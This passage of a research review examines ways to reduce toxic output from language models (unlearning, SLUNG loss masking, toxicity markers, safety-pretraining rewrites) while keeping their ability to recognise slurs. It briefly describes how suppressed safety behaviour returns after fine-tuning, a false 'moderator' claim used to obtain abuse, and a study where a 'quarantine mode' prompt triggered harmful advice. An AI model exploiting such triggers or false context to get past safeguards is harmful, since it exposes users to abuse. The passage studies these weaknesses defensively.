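The structure of these models may also let them keep recognizing toxicity after REPO. The last layer's activation at a given word is used only to predict the next word. When a moderator pastes in a comment and asks whether it is abusive, the model draws on the comment through its attention blocks, which use activations from before the last layer's output. Erasing toxicity from that output therefore wouldn't by itself prevent a correct answer. But REPO's training also changes earlier layers, so the model could still lose the ability to recognize toxicity.

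A separate detector could use the network's middle layers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes toxicity classifiers built from features inside Qwen models, and finds that the features for different languages overlap most in those layers. Such a detector might survive an edit confined to the end of the network. It would be less likely to survive the objective of Atil and colleagues, which targets the representation of toxic input in early, middle and late layers. One of Beniwal and Singh's methods also targets how the model processes input, since it finds and weakens the layers that react most differently to toxic and neutral prompts. But that method doesn't change the weights, so a developer could switch it off when using the model for moderation.

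### What researchers measure afterwards

Whether any of these methods harms detection is a question for experiments, but the usual tests don't address it.

| Study | How it scored toxic output | Other abilities it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Perspective API | Perplexity and word overlap on Wikipedia text |
| Yang and colleagues | Detoxify | Perplexity and word overlap on Wikipedia text |
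| Beniwal and Singh | Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard | Perplexity |
| Atil and colleagues | A classifier trained on the TRuST dataset | MMLU |
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | Perspective API | Perplexity and word overlap on Wikipedia text, MMLU |

None of these tests shows whether the edited model can still detect hate speech or write counterspeech. A model could forget what every slur means and still perform almost as well on MMLU and Wikipedia articles. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues even count higher perplexity on toxic text as a success, although a similar rise after filtering may mean that a model understands such text less well.

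*Let the Models Respond* (2023) comes closer to the subject because it describes training two chat models on replies to hate speech. But the training was meant to make the models less toxic, and the researchers scored the toxicity of the models' continuations. Broader guides to evaluation have the same gap. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) describes measuring safety by how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it produces inappropriate content. Barez and colleagues do include a check that harmless abilities survive, but they suggest testing general language modelling, instruction following and world knowledge.

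The claim that unlearning harms detection is therefore an inference from the filtering studies and the total variation argument. The filtering studies are an imperfect guide because an unlearned model, unlike one trained on filtered data, has learned from the toxic text and may keep much of what it learned. The total variation argument is sound, but nobody has shown how close any of these methods comes to the case where it applies.

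Researchers could test this directly with fairly little work by fitting new probes to the original and edited models and comparing them on the pairs of hateful and harmless sentences in HateCheck. Reusing the original model's probe would be misleading because it can fail on an edited model that still separates the two kinds of text. They could also ask both models to explain a slur and reply to a hateful post, because a probe can't show whether a model can still identify whom the slur insults.

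### The case for removal over suppression

Abilities that a developer has only suppressed can return after further training. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues designed REPO largely to prevent this. It only slightly worsened perplexity and exam scores, which suggests that deeper edits needn't damage a model's general abilities.

Removal also avoids relying on what users say about themselves. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safety training teaches a model to respond to context, but that this context comes only from the user. Someone who wants abusive text can claim to be a moderator collecting examples, but the claim makes no difference if the model can't write such text.

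But knowledge is hard to remove. The same paper notes that many unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of removing it, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a lost ability from harmless knowledge it kept. They consider privacy the most promising use for unlearning because the target is specific, identifiable data. Toxicity isn't confined to specific data, because ordinary words can also insult people.

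Unlearning has one practical advantage over filtering. Because it starts from a finished model, the developer can keep the original on its own servers for moderation and for building classifiers, and release only an edited copy. If the edit makes the copy worse at detecting harmful language, the developer can still use the original, but people who use the released copy can't.

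## Training a model to understand toxic text without producing it

Unlearning is applied to a model that can already write abuse. Wang and colleagues instead tried to keep a model from learning to write abuse while still training it on some abusive text. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), changes how a model learns from individual tokens during pretraining.

### How SLUNG treats each token

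In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts each token and then uses it as context for predicting later ones. Training a model to predict abusive text teaches it to write such text, but using the text as context might teach the model what it means without that side effect. SLUNG therefore keeps toxic tokens as context and changes only the loss for predicting them.

A classifier labels each token as high-risk ($l_i = 1$) or low-risk ($l_i = 0$). If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives token $i$ after reading the text before it, training minimises

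$$L = -\sum_i \big[(1 - l_i)\ln p_i + l_i f_i\big]$$

Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss, $-\ln p_i$. For high-risk tokens, Wang and colleagues tried two versions of $f_i$. The masked version sets $f_i$ to 0, so these tokens add nothing to the loss. The unlikelihood version sets $f_i$ to $\ln(1 - p_i)$, so the loss rises with the probability of the high-risk token.

Suppose the next token is a slur, and the model gives it a probability of 0.30.

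| Loss | Calculation | Value | Effect on the slur's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −ln 0.30 | 1.20 | Raises it |
| Masked | None | 0 | No direct effect |
| Unlikelihood | −ln 0.70 | 0.36 | Lowers it |

(Masking has no direct effect, but training on other tokens changes the same weights and can still move the slur's probability either way.)

The slur remains in the model's input under all three losses. Suppose the slur is spelled like a garden tool and insults people from a group of islands. A document reads: "We don't want [slur]s on this bus. She was only going home to the islands." The classifier labels the first sentence high-risk and the second low-risk. A model that doesn't connect the slur with the islands might give "islands" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.91. If the model's activations at the slur encode that connection, the probability might rise to 0.20 and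 the loss fall to 1.61. The model's attention blocks use those activations when it predicts "islands", so training can strengthen the connection. Documents about the tool continue with words like "soil" or "rust" instead, so distinguishing the slur from the tool also lowers the loss.

This works only when the harmless text depends on the toxic text. If the second sentence had been "Anyway, happy Friday", the model would have learned nothing about the slur from it.

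### The Reddit experiment

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG in the experiment that added toxic Reddit documents, about 212 million tokens in total, to the end of OLMo 1B's pretraining. A classifier scored every sentence for toxicity between 0 and 1. By these scores, 97 million tokens were harmless (below 0.0001), 34 million were definitely toxic (above 0.99) and the 81 million in between were possibly toxic. The models differed in how their training treated each group.

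| Model | Harmless sentences | Possibly toxic sentences | Definitely toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmless Reddit only | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent |
| Ordinary training | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss |

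To measure toxic output, the researchers had each model continue 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with Perspective API. To measure understanding, they fitted linear probes to the last layer's activations on 8,000 comments from CivilComments, a collection of labelled online comments, and tested them on 2,000 others. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. "Understanding" here means only that the activations separate toxic comments from others.

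Ordinary training on the toxic text produced the most abusive model. Models trained with either version of SLUNG produced less toxic output, and probes on them performed better.

The most informative comparison is between masked SLUNG and the model trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences. Both learned to predict the harmless sentences, but only masked SLUNG also had the surrounding toxic sentences in its input. Training on the harmless sentences alone did not improve the probe results, so masked SLUNG's improvement seems to come from processing the toxic sentences and not from learning how people write on Reddit.

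It is less clear why probes worked better after SLUNG than after ordinary training, which provides the same toxic context. The probes use only the last layer, which ordinary training shapes to predict the next abusive word. Perhaps that layer retains more information about the preceding text under SLUNG.

SLUNG did not remove all the risk of training on abuse, since the original OLMo still produced the least toxic output. In a smaller experiment with one run per setting, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. More toxic text improved the probes of the masked model but also made its output somewhat more toxic, though the increase was much smaller than under ordinary training. One likely reason for the increase is that the model is trained with the ordinary loss on any abuse the classifier misses.

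The unlikelihood version has a different weakness. It raised perplexity on harmless Reddit text to 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the masked version, and it slightly harmed the model when the researchers also applied it to possibly toxic sentences. This may be because the unlikelihood loss pushes hardest against the most probable tokens, whether or not they are toxic. A model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the actual next token has probability $p$, the ordinary loss pushes its score up with a force of $1 - p$, while the unlikelihood loss pushes it down with a force of $p$. A slur with a probability of 0.30 therefore gets a downward push of 0.30. But the classifier labels whole sentences, so in "You are just a [slur] to me" the word "to" also counts as high-risk. If the model gives "to" a probability of 0.90, the loss pushes it down three times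 as hard as the slur.

### Detecting a word without being able to quote it

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that SLUNG could make a model worse at some harmless tasks. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors, such as their upbringing and books, and treated only the authors' names as high-risk. This setup was meant to imitate copyrighted text, which a developer might want a model to know about but not reproduce. They asked the models about the authors, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

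| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The SLUNG models learned much of what ordinarily trained models learned, but gave about a fifth to a quarter fewer fully correct answers. They avoided the names by writing "he" or "she", or by leaving out the subject of the sentence.

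The questions contained the names, and the untrained OLMo often copied them into its answers. The SLUNG models had therefore become less likely to repeat even a word that appeared in the question. This was also true of the masked version, although its training never penalised the names.

A model trained this way on slurs might be able to detect a slur but not quote, define or translate it. This is an inference, since the experiment used invented names and one small model, but it matters for tasks that require quotation. For example, a model correcting the spelling in a witness statement might leave out the one word that shows the attack was about ethnicity.

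A model that can't say a word may still be able to explain it. The SLUNG models gave facts about authors they seldom named, so a similar model could perhaps tell the pupil that the word on her locker insults people from the islands, without repeating it. Translation is harder because the model may have to produce a slur in the other language.

Whether the model could define a slur would probably depend on how the developer labelled the training data. In the names experiment, only the names were labelled high-risk, so the models trained on the facts with the ordinary loss. In the Reddit experiment, the classifier labelled whole sentences. If it flagged the sentence "[slur] is an insult for people from the islands", the model would never learn to write the explanation.

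Rathi and Radford's medical experiment shows how much a model can lose when a developer masks nearly everything about a subject. They masked medical facts as well as the names of diseases, and the models scored about as well as guessing on multiple-choice exams. Choosing an option doesn't require writing medical text, so the models seem to have lacked the knowledge itself.

A developer who wants a model to explain slurs should therefore mask as little of the surrounding text as possible. Rathi and Radford labelled single tokens with fairly few resources by fitting a probe to the combined activations of two small language models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards. A classifier like this could use the words on both sides of an ambiguous spelling. That would help with "Dad left the [slur] out in the rain and now the blade has rusted", because the clearest clue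 comes last. Probes trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at labelling tokens. This method may suit toxicity less well than medicine, because an insult made of ordinary words may contain no single token worth masking.

If a developer forbids slurs even in quotation marks, a model that avoids them by habit already follows the rule. The same habit would be a fault under OpenAI's rule, which permits critical quotation. A developer who permits quotation could fine-tune the model to copy slurs from a user's text, but that would teach it to write them again.

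SLUNG's security advantage is also unproven, because Wang and colleagues left testing against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) to future work. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, further training undid masking more easily than it undid replacing the tokens with a placeholder. Restoring the medical ability took about 3 times as much text after masking as after RMU, and 13 times as much after replacement.

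### Labelling toxic text during pretraining

In an older method, a model learns to write both toxic and harmless text, with labels marking which is which. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They scored every sentence with a toxicity classifier and put one label before the harmless sentences and another before the toxic ones. To get harmless text from the trained model, they prompted it with the harmless label.

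When the models wrote without any other prompt, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with markers. The model with markers also did about as well as the ordinary one on general language tests. Unlikelihood training lowered toxicity too, and worked best against prompts written to provoke abuse. But it made the model very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, which is another reason for caution about the unlikelihood version of SLUNG.

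Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the markers late, for the last half or the last tenth of training. Both resulting models were more toxic than the one trained with markers throughout. This counts against Longpre and colleagues' advice to wait until after pretraining to reduce toxic output. But it is weak evidence about current practice because the models were tiny and the comparison did not include DPO, the method that worked well for Li and colleagues.

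A model trained with markers could in principle detect toxic text without a probe. If $x$ is a sentence, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{p(x \mid \text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic}) + p(x \mid \text{harmless})\,P(\text{harmless})}$$

Suppose a sentence is 20 times as probable after the toxic marker as after the harmless one, and 5% of all sentences are toxic. Then the probability that the sentence is toxic is (20 × 0.05) / (20 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 51%. But the model would have learned the distinction from the classifier's labels, so if the classifier had marked complaints about slurs as toxic, the model would do the same.

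Labels also allow a model to quote toxic text. A developer could use the toxic marker for a court transcript and switch back for everything else. Wang and colleagues object that the model still learns to write abuse, so anyone who has the weights can use the toxic marker too.

The separation may also fail when nobody uses the marker. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on much larger models, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and studied dangerous advice instead of toxic text. They first trained each model on invented documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a special mode, named by a newly created token. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with a prompt that placed it in this mode, and tested it without the token.

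The 120-billion-parameter model gave harmful advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but hadn't read the documents. But when the prompt said in ordinary words, without the special token, that the assistant was in "quarantine mode", the rate rose to 51%. The method was also unreliable at the other two sizes. At 550 billion parameters it reduced broader misbehaviour but hardly reduced the harmful advice. A simpler technique worked better on harmful advice. The researchers openly instructed a model to give such advice during fine-tuning and dropped the instruction afterwards.

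If toxicity markers behave similarly, a prompt that only resembles labelled abuse, such as a request to write like a commenter on a hateful forum, might make the model produce abuse. The two experiments differ in many ways, so this possibility is a reason to test markers on large models, not evidence that they fail.

### Rewriting harmful text with an explanation

A developer can also keep the information in a harmful page but change how the page presents it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite the moderately harmful ones as lessons, podcasts and other formats that explain why the content is sensitive. They turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, then turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

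They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text. As the trained model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data. All the models received the same safety training, then harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards. From the third row on, each row adds to the one above.

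| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Tags and the search procedure added | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it, which fits the argument for keeping knowledge of harmful text. However, the requests covered many kinds of harm, and the test measured whether the models complied, not whether they could recognise a slur. Nearly all harmful requests failed on every model before the mathematics training, so the differences between models concern how long safety training lasts.

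Rewriting can also lose the knowledge it is supposed to preserve. One original page offers a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It says that the victims were Black and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child that lynchings came from racism. Its opening lines replace the date with "a long time ago" and the Black victims with "some people", and add that the victims were hanging from trees, a detail not in the original. The same process could turn a slur into "a hurtful word". A model trained on that version might learn a lot about racism but still not recognise the slur in a post.

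The model may also fail to learn the explanation. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding more of their documents eventually made the 120-billion-parameter model worse. Its rate of harmful advice rose from 26% after 300 million tokens to 38% after 1.8 billion. They suspect that the examples of bad behaviour became more prominent than the statements limiting it to the special mode. A rewritten page that repeats an insult and then condemns it could have the same problem.

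*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the rewriting study, provides some evidence about detection. The researchers trained more models of the same size and fitted linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text. The probes worked best when the rewritten text, refusals and tags were present from the start of pretraining. Without the tags, an early start helped only slightly.

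The test favoured the tags because the probes had to learn nearly the same distinction that the tags marked. The labels for both came from a scoring system built on the judgements of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Models with an early start had also been trained on more safety data. So the result shows only that tags can make harm, as a classifier labels it, easier to find in a model's activations.

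Sam and colleagues also confirmed that filtering alone works poorly. Before any post-training, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, before the rewritten text and refusals were added. The best time to add them therefore depends on whether a developer cares more about what the model writes or how clearly it represents harm.

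Rewriting may remove the slur, while SLUNG keeps it but depends on the next sentence happening to reveal something about it. A developer could combine the two by leaving each toxic passage in the data, masking the loss on it, and placing an explanation directly after it. To predict an explanation that says whom the slur insults, the model would have to draw on the slur. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Maini and colleagues tested this combination, and it would still leave open whether the model could quote the word when someone had a good reason to ask.
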